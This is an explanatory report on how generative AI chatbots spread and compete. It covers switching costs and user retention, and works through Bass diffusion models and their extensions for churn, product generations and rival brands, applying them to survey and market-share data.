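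Outages and usage limits annoy people, but there is little evidence that they drive users away. In May 2026 Ramp's lead economist listed outages, rate limits and falling quality among the threats to Anthropic, and argued that moving to OpenAI's Codex cost almost nothing. The share of firms paying Anthropic still rose that month, though it might have risen faster without the outages. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, traces part of the poor reception of Claude 4.1 in 2025 to new weekly limits announced about two weeks earlier, but complaints on a forum don't show that users cancelled.

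Chatbots also have weak network effects, meaning they don't become much more valuable as more people use them. A messaging app is useless if your friends are on another one, but a chatbot answers just as well whatever your friends use. Awan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who predicted that this would keep one vendor from taking over the market. The prediction fits the number of chatbots people use, but no study has measured the effect directly. Coding may have an indirect network effect, since Fradkin notes that toolmakers sometimes build their products around one vendor's model, which then works better in those products than rival models do.

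### What holds users

Habit is hard to separate from satisfaction. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from another chatbot, an effect they call anchoring. But their survey asked only about tools used in the past six months, so the average leaves out people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left before then. Trust poses a similar problem. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. She concludes that users come to trust it through experience, though people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to start using it.

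Users can become attached to a particular model rather than to its vendor. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines Keep4o, a campaign by users who wanted OpenAI to preserve GPT-4o. It argues that the working habits people build around one model may not carry over to its replacement, even if the replacement can do the same tasks. A vendor that retires a model therefore risks weakening the habits that kept some customers from switching.

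Stored memory can discourage switching because a chatbot that remembers a user's job, tastes and past conversations gives more fitting answers than a rival that starts without them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* and similar papers list chat history as a switching cost but don't measure it. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, quotes a man who stays with Gemini for his hobbies because it "knows I'm crazy about birds" and who doesn't want to spend a day teaching Claude. Another participant happily takes an essay from ChatGPT to Claude for polishing. Memory probably matters more for personal conversation than for single tasks, but a few interviews can't show how many people stay because of it.

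Of the barriers to switching, integrations have the best evidence, from Kim's data on retired models, and it is mixed. Few projects left their vendor, but most had too little code to lock them in. Projects with fine-tuned models were locked in, because they would have to repeat the training elsewhere. MIT FutureTech points out that testing alternatives takes time, so developers may keep an old model even where swapping is easy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points to the permissions and automated tests that firms set up around coding agents. As evidence that such barriers matter, it notes that closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at roughly six times the price of open ones. But these barriers are lowest on OpenRouter, so the premium there more likely reflects quality, trust or reluctance to experiment.

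Contracts and security approval should keep large organisations with a vendor longest, because switching may require a legal review, a budget and permission for the new vendor to handle confidential data. Hardly anyone has measured this. Most large companies told Andreessen Horowitz's partners that they preferred established suppliers, but their answers don't show what they did. Ramp's customers, many of them small, seem to leave easily. If a cancellation rate of 4% a month continued, a vendor would lose 39% of its customers within a year. Decisions about approval can also force a switch, as in the Pentagon case. In Rogers's terms this was an authority decision, and the people who used Claude in classified systems had to change tools whether or not they wanted to.

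## Mathematical models of adoption, with one vendor and with several

Vendors' market shares have swung within months, while the number of people using generative AI has risen fairly steadily. Rogers's S-curve describes only the number of users, and he presented it mostly in words and charts. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass expressed it as an equation, which forecasters still use for new products. Other researchers have since extended the equation to cover customers who leave, products that replace one another and brands that compete.

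### The Bass model

Bass worked with durable goods such as refrigerators, which a household buys once and keeps for years. His equation is:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, from 0 at launch to 1 when adoption is complete, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. The last bracket, 1 − F, is the share who have yet to adopt, and the first bracket, p + qF, is the rate at which they adopt. The constant p represents outside influence, such as advertising and news coverage. The term qF represents imitation of earlier adopters, which grows as F grows. Multiplying F by the total number of eventual adopters, usually written m, gives the number who have adopted so far.

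Across many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. For a product with 1,000 eventual adopters, those values give the following rates.

| Adopters so far | New adopters a year from outside influence | New adopters a year from imitation | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 27 | 34 | 61 |
| 500 | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| 900 | 3 | 34 | 37 |

Adoption is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about 6.2 years here. By then, 1/2 − p/(2q), or 46%, of eventual users have adopted. If p is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve, which matches Rogers's calculation of users multiplied by non-users, and adoption is fastest at exactly 50%. A logistic curve needs some initial users, because nobody would adopt without either users or outside influence.

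Bass used "innovators" for people who adopt because of outside influence, whereas Rogers used it for the first 2.5% of adopters. With the average values, outside influence accounts for about 21% of all adopters, and some of them adopt very late.

In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, according to the RPS. A product with average p and q would have reached 19% of its ceiling in that time and would need 7.7 years to reach 62%. Generative AI has therefore spread at least twice as fast as the typical product in this literature, even if every adult will eventually use it. If its ceiling is lower, it is further along its curve and the difference is greater.

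### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A forecaster has to estimate p, q and m while adoption is still under way. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, showed that these estimates can be badly wrong. They started from a suspicious pattern in earlier studies, where the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, whichever year that was.

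They fitted the model to 12 innovations and added later observations step by step. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. They also generated artificial data from Bass's equation, because real markets may not follow it, then added random noise and tried to recover the original values. These estimates changed by about the same amount. In conditions like those that marketers face, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The error depended on the noise, the number of observations and how far adoption still was from its ceiling.

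A small market filling up quickly looks much like a large one filling up slowly until growth in the small one slows. The RPS data on generative AI illustrate this problem. The table gives the results of fitting a logistic curve to the survey's eight waves, from August 2024 to May 2026, with three assumed ceilings. The growth coefficient corresponds to q.

| Assumed ceiling | Growth coefficient (per year) | Largest miss in any wave | Forecast for May 2027 | Forecast for August 2030 |
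|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of adults under 65 | 0.79 | 1.6 points | 65% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 1.1 points | 68% | 78% |
| 100% | 0.39 | 1.0 points | 70% | 89% |

The curves with ceilings of 80% and 100% fit almost equally well. They will be about two points apart in May 2027, a difference that chance could produce between two waves, but more than 11 points apart by August 2030. The 70% ceiling fits worst, and the steady growth since 2024 also counts against it, but its error of 1.6 points is too small to rule it out. The growth coefficient halves as the assumed ceiling rises from 70% to 100%, the same trade-off that Van den Bulte and Lilien found.

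More flexible equations do not solve the problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien tried several on six innovations, and the estimates drifted more because the equations had more unknowns to estimate from the same data. Adding 20% to the ceiling does not work either. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a follow-up study, used a model in which people differ in how inclined they are to buy. It found that the estimates drift in opposite directions depending on whether the true curve leans towards early or late adoption, and nobody knows which way it leans until adoption is nearly over.

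### S-curves fitted to AI

Few researchers have fitted adoption curves to AI. Roman and Bertolotti (2026) reviewed the literature in *Toward a new AI winter?* and found only a handful of quantitative models, covering subjects such as American patents, one American university and firms in German-speaking countries.

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used a curve to estimate how soon AI agents would affect jobs in five American regions. To check their assumptions, they fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly figures from the consultancy McKinsey, which has surveyed companies about their use of AI since 2017. The growth coefficient was 0.25 a year, and the curve accounted for 70% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.70).

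That is a weak fit. Almost any smooth rising curve accounts for much of the variation in a series that mostly rises, so an R² of 0.70 is little evidence for an S-curve in particular. Nine points are also very few for estimating a speed, a midpoint and possibly a ceiling. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that company adoption did not follow a clean S-curve in those years. The survey also covers every kind of AI, including forecasting and analysis software that companies had long before ChatGPT.

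They also fitted a curve to 373 weekly figures for the share of American job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI. The coefficient was 0.13, the midpoint fell in 2030 and the R² was 0.39. Job advertisements measure demand for workers with AI skills, which may rise years after companies start using AI, or fall if the tools become easy enough for anyone to use.

For the San Francisco Bay Area, Gupta and Kumar used a coefficient of 0.85, more than six times the one from the job advertisements. They justified it as lying between the McKinsey fit and about 2.1, a value they derived from Gartner's forecast that AI agents would spread from under 5% to 40% of business applications in a year. The result depends largely on this coefficient, since the share of the Bay Area occupations they studied that pass their threshold for moderate risk by 2027 is 2.5% with 0.40, 71% with 0.85 and 87% with 1.20.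 They report this variation and rely mainly on the order in which regions are affected, which stays the same across the range.

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, argues against using a single S-curve, because each new wave of AI raises the ceiling before companies have finished adopting the last one. He scores companies from 0 to 10 on how far AI has transformed them, and models the score as the sum of three S-curves. The curves represent older machine learning and automation, then generative AI and agents, then largely autonomous systems, with midpoints 18, 36 and 60 months into a company's programme. With his values, a company would score about 4 after 27 months, and its rate of progress would have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier peak. An analyst who fitted a single curve at that point would wrongly conclude that the company's transformation was almost complete.

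Ramp's index paused in late 2025 before rising almost 12 points. This supports Barr's warning about plateaus, but it does not show that AI adoption follows three curves. Barr chose the curves' heights, speeds and midpoints rather than estimating them from adoption data. Because each curve has three unknowns, an analyst can also fit a succession of them to almost any rising series after the fact, and the method does not predict when the next wave will start.

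Roman and Bertolotti keep one curve for each technology but let its ceiling rise as related technologies develop, much as better chips and larger data centres have made chatbots useful to more people. They compared their simulations with long-run trends in computing and language models, not with surveys of users. When they added investment to the model, too much of it led to repeated booms and crashes. A moving ceiling is plausible for generative AI, but it makes forecasting even harder because there is no fixed number to estimate.

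### Users who stop

A refrigerator stays in the kitchen, but a person can give up a chatbot at any time. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, compare a growing service to a "leaking bucket", with new customers pouring in while others drain out. They write δ for the share of users who give up the category each year and N for the number of users at the moment:

dN/dt = p(m − N) + q(1 − δ)(N/m)(m − N) − δN

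The first two terms are Bass's outside influence and imitation, except that only current users influence others. The last term subtracts users who leave and become potential users again.

In this model the number of users levels off below m, the number who could ever use the service. With the average p and q, it would settle at 74% of m if 10% of users quit each year, and at 46% if 20% did. "Ceiling" can therefore mean either the number of people who will ever try the product or the number who will be using it once growth stops, and the two are equal only if nobody leaves.

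Libai and colleagues estimated the ceiling for three American services with and without this correction. They took the yearly rates at which people gave up the services from industry data and earlier research.

| Service | Users who give up each year | Ceiling if nobody left | Ceiling allowing for leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, 1984–2004 | 8% | 209 million | 255 million |
| Cable television, 1961–2004 | 16.5% | 75 million | 145 million |
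| Online banking, 1994–2003 | 16% | 43 million | 55 million |

On average, the ordinary Bass model underestimated the number of potential users by 30%. This result depends on the rates at which users are taken to leave. The equation that includes leaving produces a curve with the same mathematical form as Bass's, so those rates can't be estimated from the number of users over time. No published study gives a rate for generative AI. Ramp's figure of about 4% a month is for firms that cancel one vendor, and many of them keep paying another.

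Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model use as the sum of novelty, which fades after launch, and usefulness, which builds up slowly, so use can fall before it rises. If 30% of people try a product at launch, novelty fades at a rate of 2 a year, and useful habits approach 60% at a rate of 0.3 a year, use falls to about 19% after eight and a half months and then climbs towards 60%. The number of messages sent by ChatGPT's earliest users followed this pattern, but the main data series that Alpay and Alpay analyse is artificial. They also show that when the data stop early, an analyst cannot easily tell how fast novelty fades from how fast usefulness grows.

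### Generations of a product

In 1987 John Norton and Bass extended the model to products that replace one another, such as successive types of memory chip. Each generation has its own S-curve. A new generation takes users from the old one and attracts people for whom the old one was not good enough.

Suppose the first generation of a product has 100 potential users and the second adds 50 more. When the first has reached 90% of its potential and the second is halfway along its curve, the second has taken half of the first generation's 90 users and gained half of the 50 new ones. The second then has 70 users and the first has 45. Use of the first generation has halved, while total use has risen from 90 to 115.

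The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OpenRouter looked much like this, since the previous model lost nearly as much use as the new one gained. Norton and Bass found that p and q usually stay about the same from one generation to the next, which would let a forecaster predict a new generation from the old one. This is difficult with AI models because they often replace one another within months, and one vendor may sell several at once at different prices.

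The model also doesn't distinguish between a new generation from the same company and one from a rival. If OpenAI's customers move to OpenAI's next model, the company's share stays the same, but if they move to a better one from Google, the same curve describes a loss for OpenAI. A model of brands therefore has to include which company made each product.

### Influence within and across brands

Libai, Muller and Peres (2008), in *The Role of Within-Brand and Cross-Brand Communications in Competitive Growth*, built such a model on the idea that someone who hears about a product from a friend may buy a competitor's version. For example, a student might see a classmate using ChatGPT and then open Gemini because it is already on her phone. They call the influence of a brand's users on its own sales within-brand, and their influence on a rival's sales cross-brand.

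Take two brands that are equally good, and let A be the number of people using the first to launch and B the number using the follower. Then the first brand grows as follows:

dA/dt = (p + wA/m + cB/m)(m − A − B)

Here w is the strength of within-brand influence and c is the strength of cross-brand influence. The equation for the follower is the same with A and B swapped. The last bracket is the number of people who use neither brand.

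Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 million people, the first brand has 200 million users when the follower launches, and p is 0.015 for each brand. If w is 0.30 and c is 0.08, the first brand gains 60 million users a year and the follower about 25 million. The follower grows faster than the first brand did at its own launch, when only outside influence brought in users and it gained 15 million a year. Libai and colleagues call this a dual pattern, in which the follower takes off sooner after launch but the first brand's lead in users keeps widening. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead grows whenever w is larger than c. The first brand's share still falls from 100% as the follower gains its first users.

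They looked for this pattern in Western European mobile phone networks, where regulation had made the competing brands fairly similar, and found it in 14 of 16 countries. The balance of within-brand and cross-brand influence explained the pattern better than differences in price, customer losses or technology did. In their simulations, a follower needed growth coefficients about twice as large as the first brand's to overtake it.

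ChatGPT and Gemini fit the pattern in weekly users but not in web visits. ChatGPT gained about 400 million weekly users between October 2025 and September 2026, while Gemini gained 350 million monthly users over roughly the same period. If the proportion of Gemini's monthly users who open it each week stayed the same, ChatGPT's lead in weekly users grew by at least 50 million. Its lead in web visits, however, shrank from 5.0 billion to about 3.4 billion a month. Anthropic did not fit the pattern among Ramp's customers, because it started far behind OpenAI and overtook it. Libai and colleagues' model can reproduce that only if Anthropic's growth coefficients were much larger than OpenAI's, and it does not explain why they would be.

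Their 2009 paper adds switching between brands, which they call churn. In the model, each company loses a fixed share of its customers every year, and those who switch go to its rivals in proportion to the rivals' size. In mobile telephony, an estimated 18% of customers in South Korea and 16% in Belgium moved to a rival each year. In the new American satellite radio market, 63% of those who left a company gave up the service altogether. None of the companies they studied lost customers as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic did on Ramp.

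### How a leader loses share without losing users

A leader's share can change a lot before anyone switches. Suppose the leading chatbot has 100 million of the 125 million people who use chatbots, and one rival has the other 25 million. The number of chatbot users then doubles, and 40% of the newcomers choose the leader. It gains 50 million users and now has 150 million out of 250 million. Its share has fallen from 80% to 60%, although nobody has left and it has 50% more users.

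A vendor's new share is the average of its old share and its share of newcomers, weighted by the size of each group. Shares therefore change faster in a growing market than in a mature one. If the number of users had grown by only 10%, the leader would have kept 76% of the market with the same 40% of newcomers, and 73% even if every newcomer had chosen the rival. In a market that has stopped growing, the leader's share can fall from 80% to 60% only if a quarter of its customers leave.

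Now suppose 10% of each company's original customers switch to the other. The leader loses 10 million people and gains 2.5 million, because it started with more customers. Then suppose 50 million of the leader's users start using both companies' products.

| Step | Leader's users | Rival's users | People using any chatbot | Leader's share of all users counted | People who use the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
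| Start | 100 million | 25 million | 125 million | 80% | 80% |
| The category doubles | 150 million | 100 million | 250 million | 60% | 60% |
| 10% of the original users switch | 142.5 million | 107.5 million | 250 million | 57% | 57% |
| 50 million add the rival | 142.5 million | 157.5 million | 250 million | 47.5% | 57% |

The leader's share fell from 80% to less than half of the users counted. Newcomers account for 20 points of the fall, multi-homing (using more than one vendor) for almost ten, and switching for only three. Sensor Tower's 46.4% for ChatGPT is probably also a share of all users counted.

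ChatGPT's web traffic shows the same effect. Its share fell from 73% to about 57% in the year to October 2026, but this did not require mass switching, because growth at the other large chatbot sites would have caused the same fall even if ChatGPT's visits had stayed level.

### Limits for generative AI

Bass's equation holds p, q and m constant, which suits a product that changes little, such as a refrigerator, better than a chatbot. Since 2022 chatbots have become able to search the web, work with images and write whole programs, so someone who adopts one in 2026 is adopting a different product than someone did in 2022. In 1994 Bass and two colleagues added prices and advertising to the equation. In their version, a price cut speeds up adoption but doesn't change m, the number of people who eventually adopt. A coding agent that can do a day's work raises m, because it gives a reason to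 use AI to people who had none before.

A person can also adopt generative AI early and a particular brand late, like a programmer who started using ChatGPT in December 2022 and Claude in 2026. Many businesses likewise started with OpenAI and added Anthropic later. Rogers's adopter groups are based on when someone first adopted a technology, so they help little in predicting which brand that person will use next. Moore's advice about winning cautious buyers applies to a company that is new to them, even if they have used a rival's chatbot for years.

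Equations for several brands usually assume each person uses only one brand, and subtract all the brands' users from the ceiling to find how many people are left. This calculation fails when people use more than one brand (multi-homing). In Pew's survey, the shares of American adults who use each chatbot add up to 116%, so the formula would put non-users at minus 16% of adults, when the true figure was 51%.

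Some people use generative AI without having decided to, as with the AI summaries in Google's search results. When a company switches on a feature for all its customers, use jumps at once, without the gradual start or the imitation that produces an S-curve. Alpay and Alpay report a 12-week trial that randomly assigned 850 users to three versions of an AI tool. Use of the version most closely integrated with other software grew about twice as fast as use of the mostly standalone one. The most likely explanation is that users had to switch between programs less often, a convenience for which the Bass equation has no separate term.

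Finally, even a perfect forecast of how many people will use generative AI would not show which vendor will lead. With w at 0.30 and c at 0.08, the first brand in the example above gained 60 million users a year and the follower 25 million. If the two values were exchanged, the follower would gain 60 million and the first brand 25 million. The category would still grow by 85 million a year, because its growth depends only on the sum of w and c.

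### Testing the model on the category

Researchers can repair the model to address these objections, as the versions with churn, generations and several brands show, but each repair needs more data. Libai and colleagues considered separating people who return to a service from those who join for the first time. This would have added six unknowns to the existing eight for a market with three companies. When they tested that version on artificial data with moderate noise, it recovered fewer than three-quarters of the true values. Generative AI has far shorter records than mobile phones did, and its vendors publish few figures on how many users leave.

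A better defence is that Bass built his equation for whole categories and never meant it to predict market shares. Researchers have applied it to more than 200 products, including motels and hybrid corn. On this view, turnover among AI vendors does not count against the model, just as changes of seed company in Iowa did not. The evidence partly supports this, since generative AI use in the RPS rose in every wave after the first while vendors' shares went up and down.

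The shape of the rise is a harder test of the Bass model. Use went from almost nothing at ChatGPT's release to 45% of adults under 65 in August 2024, an average of 26 points a year. Since then it has grown by about 10 points a year, with no sign of slowing. In a Bass curve, once the growth rate has peaked, it keeps falling until adoption reaches the ceiling.

A Bass curve that starts from zero at ChatGPT's release and passes through the first and last waves of the RPS cannot have a ceiling above about 72%. A higher ceiling would require a negative q, meaning that existing users discourage others from adopting. Even at 72%, the curve overestimates each of the six waves in between by two to three points. A looser fit can stay within about two and a half points of every wave, but only if imitation, the mechanism Rogers considered most important, is set to zero. The logistic curves in the earlier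 table fit much better because they leave out the first 21 months. The one with a 100% ceiling, extended backwards, puts use at 28% in the month ChatGPT came out.

Records from home computers show a similar problem. About 9% of American households had used ChatGPT by late 2023. Another 2.6% started using it in the next half-year, and 4.4% in the half-year after that. Growth slowed and then sped up again, whereas a Bass curve can speed up and slow down only once. School holidays may explain part of the slowdown, and the records leave out phone use.

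Both series could reflect an early rush of people who tried ChatGPT because it was in the news, followed by slower growth as the products improved. Successive curves or a rising ceiling would also fit. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, because the RPS had no questions about generative AI until 2024, when the early rush was already over.
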